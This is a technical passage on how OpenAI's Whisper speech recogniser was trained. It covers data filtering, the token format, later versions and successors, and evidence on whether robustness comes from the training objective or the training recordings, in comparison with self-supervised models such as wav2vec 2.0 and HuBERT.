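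Radford and colleagues cite earlier studies in which speech recognisers trained on several transcribed datasets at once performed better on new ones. But transcribed data was scarce. SpeechStew, a mixture of seven existing datasets, contained 5,140 hours, while self-supervised training had already used a million hours of audio without transcripts. Two other groups had collected 10,000 and 30,000 hours by accepting less reliable transcripts. Radford and colleagues thought that nobody had taken this trade of quality for quantity far enough, and that "simple scaling of weakly supervised pre-training has been underappreciated". They used a standard encoder-decoder Transformer so that architectural improvements would not confound the results.

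### Where the transcripts came from

Radford and colleagues collected audio from the web that already had transcripts, and kept 680,000 hours of it. They wanted the recordings to be as varied as possible, because variety helps a model cope with new voices and rooms. Variety in transcript quality has no such benefit, and they found many poor transcripts when they first inspected the data.

Many of the transcripts collected to train Whisper were the output of older speech recognisers. A model trained on them would learn to write like those recognisers, in what Radford and colleagues call "transcript-ese". Older recognisers often leave out features that are hard to infer from sound, such as exclamation marks, commas, paragraph breaks and capital letters. Radford and colleagues therefore used these omissions to detect and remove machine-generated transcripts. For example, a transcript is unlikely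 to have been written by a person if it is entirely in capitals, entirely in lower case, or has no commas. They left the remaining transcripts almost unchanged, so Whisper learned to produce punctuation and capitalisation directly, unlike wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT when fine-tuned on LibriSpeech.

One program identified the language of the speech, and another identified the language of the text. If the two languages matched, the pair became a transcription example. If they differed and the text was English, it became a translation example. All other mismatches were discarded. The spoken-language detector sometimes failed badly. Whisper's training data include 9,000 hours labeled as Welsh speech with English translations, more than for French or Spanish, because the detector mistook a large amount of English speech with English captions for Welsh. These errors make up most of the 9,000 hours.

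Radford and colleagues also removed near-duplicate transcripts and cut the audio into 30-second segments, each paired with its text. They kept some of the segments without speech so that the model would learn to recognise silence. After training a first model, they measured its error rate on each data source and inspected the sources by hand, starting with those that were both large and full of errors. They found transcripts that covered only part of the recording or were out of sync with it, and machine captions that the filtering rules had missed. To keep test material out of the training data, they compared transcripts with the test sets they thought most likely to overlap. They name only one of these sets, a collection of TED talks.

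OpenAI never published the dataset, so outsiders cannot check it for other overlaps or measure what each filter contributed. In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) publicly rebuilt the procedure for English, starting from 3 million hours of web audio. They trained Whisper's smallest architecture on differently filtered versions of this collection and averaged the WER over 14 test sets. In the table, each row after the first adds one filter or pair of filters to the language check.

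| Filter | Hours left | Average WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language check only | 2,010,000 | 37.2 |
| Remove transcripts mostly in capitals or mostly in lower case | 1,368,000 | 32.4 |
| Remove transcripts with repeated lines | 1,208,000 | 22.7 |
| Remove repeated lines and transcripts mostly in capitals | 1,140,000 | 21.9 |
| Remove transcripts that differ too much from an automatic one | 909,000 | 20.7 |

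Radford and colleagues describe a check on capitals, but it helps much less than removing transcripts in which a line repeats the one before it, a filter they do not mention. Once those transcripts were gone, removing lower-case transcripts as well made the result slightly worse (22.6%). The most effective filter compares the uploaded transcript with an automatic transcript of the same audio, and drops the audio and its uploaded transcript if the two versions disagree on too many words. Machine transcripts are therefore useful for checking other transcripts, even though they make bad training targets. This filter also means that a recogniser's output affects which "found" transcripts are used, as it did when Radford and colleagues ranked their sources by a first model's errors.

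These figures come from a model with 39 million parameters, and Ngo and colleagues found that the smallest model gained the most from filtering short recordings. Still, training on less than half of the data led to a little over half as many errors, so the phrase "simple scaling" understates the work of choosing the data. The recipe itself works, since Ngo and colleagues' medium-sized model, trained with all the filters in place, had an average WER of 12.8%, against 12.4% for the Whisper model of the same size.

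### Predicting the next piece of text

Whisper's encoder takes a 30-second segment as a spectrogram of 3,000 columns, each covering a 25-millisecond window, and outputs 1,500 vectors. Each column holds the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band. The bands follow the mel scale, which is finer at low frequencies than at high ones, roughly like human hearing. The encoder receives the whole segment, with no masked stretches to fill in.

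The prediction happens in the decoder. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, plus special markers. For each position in the transcript, the decoder assigns a probability to every token, and training raises the probability of the correct one. With $x$ as the spectrogram, $E(x)$ as the encoder's vectors, $y_i$ as the token at position $i$, and $S$ as the set of positions that count, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in S} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, E(x))$$

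Whisper is trained with the same kind of classification loss as HuBERT, but the classes are text tokens instead of cluster labels, and the decoder can use the correct preceding text as well as the audio.

Because the decoder predicts each word from the earlier text as well as the audio, the encoder gets the most correction on words that are hard to guess from the text. Suppose that in "she put the red kettle on the stove", the decoder would give "stove" a probability of 0.3 from the preceding words alone and 0.98 with the encoder's vectors. The audio then lowers the loss for that word from 1.20 to 0.02. "Red" is harder to guess, so its probability from the text alone might be 0.01. If the audio also raised that to 0.98, the loss would fall from 4.61 to 0.02. The decoder also becomes a language model that can continue a sentence plausibly with little help from the audio, which is one source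 of the invented text for which Whisper is known.

### One segment, token by token

A transcription service usually combines several programs, such as ones that detect speech, identify the language and add punctuation. Radford and colleagues wanted a single model to do all of this, so they wrote the tasks into the target sequence as special markers. The following table shows the sequence for an invented segment in which one person asks a question, another answers, and after a long silence someone begins a sentence that the 30-second limit cuts off.

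| Step | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "We're going to be late." | text from the previous segment, as context only |
| 2 | start marker | the transcript begins here |
| 3 | marker for English | the language, one of 99 |
| 4 | marker for transcription | the task |
| 5 | 0.00 seconds | start of the first caption |
| 6 | "Where did you put the keys?" | its text |
| 7 | 1.80 seconds | its end |
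| 8 | 2.40 seconds | start of the second caption |
| 9 | "On the hook, I think." | its text |
| 10 | 3.90 seconds | its end |
| 11 | 28.60 seconds | start of the unfinished sentence, without its text |
| 12 | end marker | the transcript ends here |

Only some training examples include the text in the first step, and it does not count towards the loss. Everything after it does, including the language and the times. Radford and colleagues hoped that including this text would teach the model to use earlier sentences to resolve unclear sounds. If the speech were French and the text English, the third step would be the marker for French and the fourth the marker for translation. If nobody spoke, the model would have to predict a no-speech marker instead. Some examples contain a "no timestamps" marker and then only text. For these, the training program cuts off the audio before the unfinished sentence,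 so that the model is never trained to leave out speech in the audio.

After training, developers can use the markers to control what Whisper does. Whisper predicts the language by default, but a developer can set it in advance, or switch from transcription to translation by changing one token. The time markers come in steps of 20 milliseconds, the length of one encoder frame, and allow Whisper to transcribe recordings of any length. After each segment, the software moves the 30-second window to the last predicted time. In the example, the next window would begin at 28.60 seconds and contain the unfinished sentence from its first word.

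A wrong time marker spoils the next window too, and the decoder sometimes repeats itself. Radford and colleagues added a set of rules, which they call a workaround, to catch such failures. For example, if a passage of output compresses to less than about 40% of its size, it is probably repetitive, and the software tries again with more randomness. The full set of rules lowered the average WER on seven collections of long recordings from 11.0% to 10.0%. Users don't have to fine-tune Whisper, but they do depend on thresholds that its developers set by hand, which qualifies the claim that it works out of the box.

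### How much the targets contain

Whisper's targets contain much less detail about the sound than HuBERT's. If an actor mutters a sentence and a child shouts it, Whisper has to predict the same words for both, and only the timestamps can differ. HuBERT has to predict a cluster label for every masked frame, so a longer vowel has more labels, and the same vowel in a different voice may have different ones.

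A rough calculation shows the size of the gap. Neither Radford and colleagues nor Hsu and colleagues make this comparison, and the results are upper bounds worked out from their published settings. Hsu and colleagues mask about 28 of the 50 frames in each second, and a choice among their 500 labels carries at most 9 bits. Whisper's speakers might say 150 words a minute, or about three tokens a second, and a choice among 50,000 tokens carries at most 16 bits:

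$$\text{HuBERT: } 28 \times 9 \approx 250 \text{ bits per second} \qquad \text{Whisper: } 3 \times 16 \approx 50 \text{ bits per second}$$

Time markers would add about 8 bits per second to Whisper's total if captions lasted four seconds on average. Whisper's figure is plausible, given that *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on the working memory behind speech, puts the information rate of spoken languages at around 35–40 bits per second. By this count, HuBERT's objective supplies about five times as much information per second of audio as Whisper's.

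HuBERT's advantage disappears when the calculation covers the whole training set. HuBERT masks different frames on each pass through a recording, so all 50 labels per second eventually count. That makes at most 97 billion bits for 60,000 hours of audio, compared with about 118 billion for Whisper's 680,000 hours. Transcripts provide fewer bits per hour, but Whisper makes up for this with eleven times as much audio.

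Both figures are too high as measures of how much there is to learn. HuBERT's labels are partly redundant because neighbouring frames of the same vowel often share a label, and Whisper's decoder can predict many tokens from the preceding text alone.

The figures also don't show what the encoder's vectors contain. The vectors have to contain enough information to predict the target, but neither objective penalises them for containing more. They have plenty of room for it, since Whisper Medium's encoder produces 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers each for every second of audio. Predicting text may even require information that the text leaves out. One person's vowel in "bet" can sound like another person's vowel in "bat", so an encoder that represents the speaker's voice can tell the two words apart more reliably. Similarly, an encoder that represents background noise may be better able to discount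 it. This information could be strong in the middle layers and weak in the last one, from which the decoder reads.

OpenAI's model card for large-v3 warns that Whisper models may be able to recognise particular individuals without further training, although OpenAI has not evaluated them thoroughly on speaker tasks. *SpeechDx* (Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to infer what an encoder represents from what it was trained to predict. Bhalla and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the frozen output of 12 encoders, including Whisper, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, to detect conditions such as depression, stuttering and Parkinson's disease. Large speech models did best overall, even though transcripts do not state speakers' diagnoses, but none of the encoders was reliable across all conditions. The comparison does not separate the effects of self-supervision and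 training on transcripts, because the paper describes the self-supervised models as also fine-tuned for transcription.

### What Whisper does without fine-tuning

Whisper performs well at its main purpose. On English recordings outside LibriSpeech, it made less than half as many errors as a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, though the wider range of its training audio may explain much of the difference. Radford and colleagues also compared it with professional transcribers on 25 recordings of broadcasts, phone calls and meetings. A service in which people corrected computer output had a WER 1.15 percentage points lower than Whisper's, and services that relied on people alone were ahead by only a fraction of a point.

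The results in other languages are mixed. On Multilingual LibriSpeech, XLS-R, the multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0, had a WER of 10.9% after fine-tuning, while Whisper had 7.3% without any. On VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings, XLS-R did better, with 10.6% to Whisper's 13.6%. Radford and colleagues suspect that the competing models benefited from having VoxPopuli audio in their pretraining and about ten times as many transcribed hours per language for fine-tuning as in Multilingual LibriSpeech. If so, fine-tuning is still the better choice for someone with plenty of transcribed speech of exactly the kind they need. The two models' transcripts were standardised differently, so small differences in WER would mean little.

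The advantage of text is clearest in translation, which a model cannot learn from audio alone. On CoVoST2, a test of translation into English, Whisper scored 29.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation (higher is better). XLS-R scored 22.1 after fine-tuning on the dataset's own examples. Whisper was trained on 68,000 hours of translated speech from the web in the languages concerned, compared with 861 hours in CoVoST2's training set. For languages with a lot of data, though, Whisper scored 36.2, below the best earlier system's 38.2.

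Radford and colleagues compared models trained on many languages and tasks with English-only models, matching the amount of computation used to train each on English transcription. Small multilingual models were worse at English than the English-only ones, but the largest were better, so training on other languages and on translation evidently helped them with English.

It remains unclear which part of Whisper makes it robust. Radford and colleagues suspected that the robustness comes partly from what the decoder has learned about language. They suggested testing this by training Whisper's encoder with CTC and no decoder, and by adding a language model to wav2vec 2.0 to see how much closer it comes to Whisper. The answer matters to anyone who wants to reuse the encoder alone, because if the decoder accounts for most of Whisper's success, accurate transcripts are weak evidence that the encoder's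 representations are good.

### Later versions and what replaced them

OpenAI released three more versions of the largest model. The table gives their average WER on 14 English test sets, as measured by Ngo and colleagues.

| Version | Released | Main changes | Average WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | September 2022 | | 12.2 |
| large-v2 | December 2022 | 2.5 times as many passes through the data, with random distortions | 12.1 |
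| large-v3 | November 2023 | about 5 million hours of audio, 128 frequency bands, a marker for Cantonese | 11.7 |
| large-v3-turbo | October 2024 | 4 decoder layers instead of 32 | 12.1 |

The distortions used to train large-v2 are standard ways to stop a model from memorising its training data. One blanks out parts of the spectrogram, another skips layers at random, and the third varies how words split into tokens. Most of the Whisper results that Radford and colleagues report are for large-v2.

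Large-v2 supplied the transcripts for four fifths of large-v3's training data. This is pseudo-labelling, the method to which Hsu and colleagues had objected, and it seems at odds with the earlier effort to remove machine transcripts. Unlike the older systems, however, large-v2 includes punctuation and capitals, so its output lacks their most obvious faults. Any mistakes it makes consistently can still pass to large-v3. In a model card partly written by Hugging Face, which hosts the model, OpenAI reports 10% to 20% fewer errors than with large-v2 across a wide variety of languages. In English the improvement was only about 3%, and on VoxPopuli's English recordings the WER rose from 7.3% to 9.5%.

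Willison reports in *Whisper large-v3-turbo model* that the turbo version has 809 million parameters, about half as many as large-v3, and that OpenAI says it runs eight times as fast. OpenAI cut the decoder from 32 layers to four, then fine-tuned the smaller model. The small increase in errors suggests that Whisper does not need a deep decoder to transcribe well, which is some evidence that the encoder does most of the processing needed for transcription. This is not the test that Radford and colleagues had in mind, because the four remaining layers still form a language model and the encoder was first trained with all 32.

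OpenAI trains its newer transcription models differently from Whisper. According to its *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (2025), gpt-4o-transcribe, released in March 2025, builds on the general model GPT-4o and combines extensive pretraining on audio with a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces output and is adjusted according to a score. Radford and colleagues had proposed reinforcement learning in 2022 as a remedy for repetition and invented text, because training a model to predict the next token never tests it on a complete transcript it has produced. They had also left open whether self-supervised pretraining would improve Whisper further. OpenAI does not say in the announcement whether the new audio pretraining was self-supervised or how many hours of audio it used.

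GPT-Transcribe followed in July 2026. It halved Whisper's error rate on 22 Common Voice languages, and IT之家 reported that its error rate on everyday recordings in nine languages was 8.98%, compared with 15.21% for Whisper. Most of this progress came before GPT-Transcribe. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe*, GPT-Realtime-Whisper, a streaming model from earlier in 2026, had an error rate of 20.33% on the same Common Voice languages, only about one point higher than GPT-Transcribe's.

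OpenAI no longer leads this field. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor but can't catch ElevenLabs* reports that GPT-Transcribe had a WER of 3.31% in a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, behind models from ElevenLabs, Google and Mistral. On December 3, 2026, Microsoft, which developed WavLM, advertised transcription in 65 languages for $0.10 per hour of audio (*MAI-Transcribe-2.5*, 2026), while GPT-Transcribe costs $0.27.

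Whisper still does some things that its successors at OpenAI do not. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) advised developers to keep Whisper if they needed subtitle files, and to keep a model that supports timestamps or translation if they needed those. Radford and colleagues had built these tasks into Whisper's token sequence. A month later, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its hosted Whisper model on February 26, 2027, though anyone can still download the published weights. OpenAI offers GPT-Transcribe only as an online service that returns text, so researchers who want to examine the encoder of an OpenAI speech recogniser still have to use Whisper.

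## Objective or recordings: where robustness to new voices, rooms and noise comes from

The third view is that robustness depends only on the recordings, so a model is robust to the kinds of voices, rooms and noise in its training audio, whatever it was trained to predict. *Whisper-AT* (2023), which reuses Whisper's encoder to label background sounds, takes this position. It describes Whisper's architecture as standard and says Whisper differs from earlier speech recognisers mainly in its training data, which is far larger and more varied than the audiobook collections.

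An experiment with synthetic speech supports this view. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Pretraining Robust ASR Foundation Model with Acoustic-Aware Data Augmentation*, used a single synthetic voice to read out sentences from a collection of 11 million written conversations. They then trained a model with the architecture of Whisper's 74-million-parameter version to transcribe the audio. Its WER was close to 0 on new sentences in the synthetic voice but above 100% on real speech, where it repeated letters and words. When they used 54 synthetic voices and randomly varied the pitch, speed and loudness, the WER on LibriSpeech fell to between 70% and 80%, then climbed above 100% again as training continued. This is an extreme case, because synthetic voices vary much less than real ones, but it shows that training a model to predict text from audio is not enough to make it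 robust.

### Equal on audiobooks, far apart elsewhere

The best-known evidence on robustness is Radford and colleagues' comparison of Whisper large-v2 with a Large wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. Both have a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test set, but on twelve English test sets from other sources, wav2vec 2.0 averages 31.2% and Whisper 13.4%. (The published averages, 29.3% and 12.8%, also include LibriSpeech's harder test set.) Whisper does better on all twelve sets, though they overlap somewhat, since one is a subset of Common Voice and two others contain the same meetings recorded in different ways.

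Those meetings show the effect of the room. With headset microphones, wav2vec 2.0 has a WER of 37.0% and Whisper 16.9%. With a single distant microphone, the figures rise to 67.6% and 36.4%. Distance roughly doubles the errors of both models, and Whisper does better because it starts with far fewer.

Radford and colleagues describe the gap with a measure called effective robustness, which comes from research on image recognition. It asks how much better a model does on unfamiliar data than its score on a reference dataset would lead one to expect. Let $x$ be a model's WER on LibriSpeech clean and $y$ its average WER elsewhere, and let $\beta(x)$ be the average WER elsewhere that is typical of LibriSpeech-trained models with the same $x$. Then

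$$\text{effective robustness} = \beta(x) - y$$

If the wav2vec 2.0 model is typical of models with a 2.7% WER on LibriSpeech clean, Whisper's effective robustness is 31.2 − 13.4 = 17.8 percentage points. The smallest English-only Whisper model, with 39 million parameters, shows why this measure is useful. Its WER on LibriSpeech clean is 5.6%, about three times the best wav2vec 2.0 model's 1.8%, but its average WER on the twelve other sets is lower, at 21.8% against 24.6%.

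However, effective robustness does not compare the two models on equal terms, because wav2vec 2.0 was trained on LibriSpeech and Whisper was not. Part of Whisper's apparent robustness therefore reflects wav2vec 2.0's specialisation in audiobooks. The measure also describes a gap in performance without explaining its cause.

In a second test, Radford and colleagues added noise to LibriSpeech recordings and compared Whisper with 14 other models, 12 of them pretrained or fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. They used either white noise, a steady hiss, or pub noise, which includes the chatter of a crowded bar. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, the speech has 10,000 times the power of the noise; at 10 decibels it has ten times the power, and at 0 decibels the two are equal. Many of the other models made fewer errors than Whisper at 40 decibels, but all 14 made more errors than Whisper when pub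 noise brought the ratio below 10 decibels.

Whisper's developers did not add artificial noise to its training audio, so it presumably learned to handle noise from the noisy recordings collected from the web. *On the Transferability of Whisper-based Representations* (Chemudupati, Tahaei and colleagues, 2023) also reports promising results for Whisper's representations under noise and echo on tasks other than transcription. But the pub-noise test doesn't show that predicting text was necessary. The two models that did best in mild noise, both from NVIDIA, had also learned from transcripts, and Whisper overtook them too once the noise was strong.

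### What differs between the two models

The wav2vec 2.0 model in this comparison learned from audiobooks in both stages of training, first without transcripts and then with them. It therefore differs from Whisper in its training objective, audio and labelled speech. Unlike Whisper, it also has no decoder.

Radford and colleagues tested other models that differ in fewer ways. Ngo and colleagues list nearly all the same scores in their 2025 comparison, along with those of newer Whisper models and their own OLMoASR. The last column of the table below shows the average score on the twelve sets from outside LibriSpeech.

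| Model | Audio without transcripts | Audio with transcripts | WER, LibriSpeech clean (%) | Average WER elsewhere (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2T Large | none | LibriSpeech | 3.3 | 40.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | LibriSpeech | LibriSpeech | 2.7 | 31.2 |
| HuBERT Large | 60,000 hours of audiobooks | LibriSpeech | 2.0 | 26.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, "robust" version | the same plus about 3,000 hours of phone calls and Common Voice | LibriSpeech | 2.6 | 25.2 |
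| NVIDIA Conformer-CTC Large | none | a mixture of datasets | 2.1 | 12.7 |
| OLMoASR large, version 2 | none | 680,000 hours of English web audio | 2.7 | 14.0 |
| Whisper large-v2 | none | 680,000 hours of web audio | 2.7 | 13.4 |
| Whisper large-v3 | none | about 5 million hours, mostly with machine transcripts | 2.0 | 13.2 |

S2T Large is an encoder-decoder Transformer trained only on LibriSpeech recordings and their transcripts. It predicts text, as Whisper does, and has the worst average in the table. The wav2vec 2.0 model in the second row used the same recordings and transcripts but first learned to predict hidden audio, and its average is about ten points better. The two models also differ in architecture, and another Transformer trained on LibriSpeech transcripts, with a separate language model, averages 35.4%. Still, the comparison gives no evidence that predicting text makes a model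 robust when all its training audio comes from audiobooks, and if anything it favors the self-supervised objective.

The "robust" version of wav2vec 2.0 fits the third view poorly. Its pretraining audio included phone calls and Common Voice, yet its average WER is barely one point lower than HuBERT Large's. It improves mainly on phone calls, with a WER of 23.4% on the CallHome test set against HuBERT's 29.6%. On Common Voice, its WER is 20.3%, compared with 20.8% for HuBERT and 9.0% for Whisper large-v2, neither of which was trained on that dataset as far as their developers report. Including a kind of recording in pretraining was evidently not enough, though Common Voice made up only about 1% of the pretraining audio and the pretraining used no transcripts.

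NVIDIA's Conformer-CTC, which has no decoder and was trained on transcripts of many kinds of speech, has the lowest average. Its training mixture resembles SpeechStew, so it probably includes recordings from some of the datasets used in the tests, and its average is not a fair measure of performance on unfamiliar speech. The big drop in the table, from about 25% to about 13%, is between models whose transcripts all come from audiobooks and models whose transcripts come from varied speech. Neither transcripts alone nor varied audio alone produced this drop in these models.

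### How much the number of hours explains

Whisper's training set is also much larger. To measure the effect of its size, Radford and colleagues trained medium-sized Whisper models on random subsets of it, with the same architecture and objective.

| Hours of training data | Average WER, English (%) |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 |
| 6,811 | 19.6 |
| 13,621 | 14.4 |
| 27,243 | 12.3 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 |
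| 681,070 | 9.9 |

The 30.5% in the first row isn't comparable with the 29.3% for wav2vec 2.0, so the two figures don't show that Whisper needs thousands of hours of transcripts to catch up. Both are averages over twelve English test sets, but they can't be the same twelve, because the released medium model averages 13.6% on the sets used for the wav2vec 2.0 figure and the full-data model in this table averages 9.9%.

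In the table, Whisper trained on 54,486 hours, fewer than HuBERT Large used, comes within one point of its result with all 681,070 hours. Having eleven times as many hours as HuBERT is therefore unlikely to be the main reason Whisper performs better on unfamiliar English speech. The smaller training sets are random samples of the full set, so they still include recordings from across the web. A model trained on 54,000 hours of audiobooks might do much worse.

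Ngo and colleagues found a similarly flat curve with a 74-million-parameter model. They varied the amount of distinct training audio from about 50,000 to 1 million hours and kept the total amount of audio processed during training the same. The twentyfold increase in distinct audio lowered the average WER on short recordings by only 2.1 points. They note that a model this small may be unable to benefit from more data.

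The clearest evidence that variety matters more than hours comes from *OWLS* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a set of 13 multilingual models that predict text in the same way as Whisper. Chen and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 11,000 to 180,000 hours from one collection of 25 public datasets. Performance on several languages, including Korean, Polish and Dutch, stopped improving at around 22,000 hours. When they added 180,000 hours of YouTube audio from the YODAS collection, error rates for these languages fell sharply. This step also doubled the amount of data, but earlier doublings had done little for the same languages.

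Model size also affects error rates. On six English test collections, including meetings, financial calls and parliamentary speeches, the average WER of the OWLS models fell from 12.1% with 250 million parameters to 6.3% with 9 billion. A large model can therefore look more robust than a small one even if its training recordings and objective are no better.

### Changing the recordings of a model that predicts text

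Liu and colleagues also trained Whisper's 74-million-parameter architecture on LibriSpeech alone. They tested this model and OpenAI's version on English spoken with a foreign accent and on two collections of children's speech.

| Training data | LibriSpeech clean | Foreign accents | Schoolchildren | Young children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 14.85 | 56.57 | 77.28 | 90.44 |
| LibriSpeech with altered voices, longer training | 8.58 | 40.28 | 58.04 | 82.67 |
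| OpenAI's 680,000 hours | 5.93 | 21.99 | 31.74 | 50.88 |

These models differ only in their training data and the details of training, and the one trained on audiobooks makes more than twice as many errors on accented speech. The gap reflects the amount of training data, not just its variety. The audiobook model's WER is poor even on LibriSpeech, at 14.85%, so 960 hours were too few for this architecture to learn to transcribe well even the kind of speech it was trained on.

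For the second row, Liu and colleagues raised and lowered the pitch of the recordings, changed their loudness, and stretched, shortened or reordered small parts of the vowels. This added no new words to the training set, but the WER on schoolchildren fell by 19.24 points. Part of this gain came from training three times as long. When training length was equal, altering the voices lowered the WER from 77.28% to 63.08%. They conclude that robustness depends mainly on variety in sound, not variety in language. The results are better evidence that varied sound helps than that varied language doesn't, because the study never compared a small range of texts with a large one in equally varied real voices.

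Open reproductions of Whisper allow a comparison on a larger scale. *Reproducing Whisper-Style Training Using an Open-Source Toolkit and Publicly Available Data* (2023) introduced OWSM, which uses Whisper's multitask format but is trained on public research datasets. *OWSM v3.1* (2024) replaced the encoder with E-Branchformer and kept the same amount of training data. The new version did better than the earlier one on the vast majority of test sets and ran up to 25% faster. Architecture therefore also affects results across many kinds of speech, so comparisons of objectives or training data are less reliable when the architecture varies too.

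Ngo and colleagues trained the same 244-million-parameter model on the English part of OWSM's collection (113,000 hours) and, separately, on an equal amount of their own filtered web audio. The web-trained model had a lower average WER on short recordings, although the gap shrank to 0.2 points in the longest training runs. The gap was larger on long recordings. The OWSM-trained model had an advantage on many of the tests because OWSM's collection includes training recordings from the same datasets. It includes none from two of the test sets, CHiME-6 (recorded at dinner parties) and CORAAL (interviews with African American speakers). On those two, the web-trained model was clearly more robust relative to its LibriSpeech score. OWSM's collection is itself a varied mixture of research datasets, so this experiment probably understates the gain from training on web audio instead of audiobooks.

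### Changing the recordings of a model that learns from audio alone

Hsu, Sriram and colleagues (2021) made the most careful study of this question for wav2vec 2.0, in *Robust wav2vec 2.0*. They pretrained the Base model on every combination of audiobooks, TED talks and phone calls, then fine-tuned each version on ten hours of transcribed speech from one of these sources. They kept the objective and architecture the same, and every version used a language model trained on text from the same domain as the test speech.

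The pretraining recordings made a large difference even without transcripts. A model pretrained and fine-tuned on audiobooks had a WER of 36.5% on phone calls. When Hsu and colleagues added phone calls to the pretraining audio but still fine-tuned only on audiobooks, the WER fell to 16.1%.

This shows that a model benefits from audio that matches the test. Hsu and colleagues also tested whether variety helps with unfamiliar kinds of speech, using newspaper text read aloud, Common Voice and European Parliament speeches, none of which they had used in training. The next table gives the average WER on these three sources for the models fine-tuned on audiobooks.

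| Pretraining audio | Approximate hours | Average WER on unfamiliar sources (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 450 | 20.4 |
| Audiobooks | 960 | 19.7 |
| Phone calls | 2,300 | 26.9 |
| TED talks and audiobooks | 1,410 | 16.6 |
| TED talks and phone calls | 2,750 | 19.5 |
| Audiobooks and phone calls | 3,260 | 17.7 |
| All three | 3,710 | 17.0 |

Pretraining on any two sources gave a better result than pretraining on either one alone. The number of hours can't explain this, since phone calls supplied the most audio and gave the worst result by themselves. But adding 2,300 hours of phone calls to TED talks and audiobooks made the average result slightly worse, perhaps because a telephone line removes the higher frequencies and none of the three tests used telephone speech. When the models were fine-tuned on phone calls, the one pretrained on all three sources did best.

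Hsu and colleagues also held the pretraining audio at 450 hours and changed only the mixture. After fine-tuning on audiobooks, the WER on LibriSpeech's harder development set was 16.08% with no audiobooks in the pretraining mixture, 12.61% when they made up a quarter of it, and 10.75% when they made up all of it. The first quarter accounted for about two thirds of the total gain. A pretraining collection may need only a modest amount of each kind of speech.

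The same approach worked with the Large model and a lot of data. A supervised model trained on LibriSpeech had a WER of 27.5% on a set of phone conversations. wav2vec 2.0, pretrained on audiobooks, phone calls and Common Voice and fine-tuned on the same LibriSpeech transcripts, had 13.0%. Fine-tuning on transcribed phone calls instead lowered this to 7.7%. Audio without transcripts therefore closed

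$$\frac{27.5 - 13.0}{27.5 - 7.7} \approx 73\%$$

of the gap between having no training data from phone calls and having transcribed calls. On two other sets of calls the share was 66% and 71.5%. On TED talks, which it had not used at all, this wav2vec 2.0 model had a WER of 5.4%, slightly better than a supervised model whose training included transcribed TED talks (5.7%).

It is harder to say what makes one recording more useful than another. In *Measuring the Impact of Domain Factors in Self-Supervised Pre-Training*, Sanabria, Hsu and colleagues (2022) altered natural speech or synthesised new speech so that the pretraining audio differed in only one respect, such as accent or sentence structure. Phonetic differences affected transcription considerably, and grammatical differences far less. This agrees with what Liu and colleagues found for a model that predicts text.

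Whetten, Parcollet and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Data Selection Strategies for Pre-training Self-Supervised Speech Models*, conclude that the length of utterances matters more than the diversity or quantity of the data. They pretrained models on different selections from a large collection. Keeping only the longest utterances, which made up half of the collection, gave better transcription than using everything and cut pretraining time by 24%. Because they selected from existing recordings, their study doesn't test the effect of adding a kind of speech that the collection lacks, as Hsu and colleagues did. But it suggests that web audio might help partly because it comes in long stretches, and not only because it is varied.

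*What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (2023) compared models on read speech and on phone conversations. The pretraining audio may explain some differences in performance, such as those between WavLM Large, which was trained on a mixture of audio, and the models trained on read speech. But the pattern across layers depended on the pretraining objective and was the same for both kinds of test speech.

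### Changing the objective

Few studies vary the objective and hold everything else fixed. Misra, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Supervised and Unsupervised Pre-Training of End-to-End Models*, compared pretraining on untranscribed audio from the target domain with pretraining on transcribed audio from outside it, using several encoder designs. Both lowered the WER, by 15% to 30% where the transcribed audio came from a different type of speech. The comparison is useful for choosing between these two resources, but it changes the recordings and the objective together by design.

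*UniSpeech at scale* (2021) instead adds untranscribed audio to the 65,000 hours of transcribed speech used to train its baseline. On two tests that resembled the transcribed speech, the added audio hardly helped, lowering the WER from 8.33% to 8.16% and from 15.2% to 15.15%. On recordings sampled at 8 kHz, it lowered the WER from 27.69% to 23.39%. The untranscribed audio contained many such recordings and the transcribed speech contained none. This fits the third view well, because self-supervised training helped mainly where it supplied a kind of audio that the transcribed speech lacked.

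Differences in architecture can easily hide the effect of the training objective, as a comparison on disordered speech shows. In *Investigating Self-supervised Pretraining Frameworks for Pathological Speech Recognition*, Violeta, Huang and Toda (2022) fine-tuned models on Japanese spoken with an electrolarynx, a device that replaces the vibration of the vocal cords. The best self-supervised system, based on WavLM, had a character error rate of 41.8%. A supervised model pretrained on transcribed LibriSpeech audio had 27.9%, despite using about a hundredth as much pretraining audio, but another supervised model pretrained on the same data had 61.5%. These two supervised models differ mainly in the type of encoder, yet the gap between them is more than twice the gap between the better one and the WavLM system.

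Radford and colleagues suspected that Whisper's decoder contributes to its robustness. The OWSM project's OWSM-CTC model has no decoder. Ngo and colleagues report that it averages 7.0% WER on seven English test sets, compared with 6.8% for the OWSM model of similar size that has a decoder. The decoder seems to contribute little on these tests, although many of them resemble OWSM's training data.

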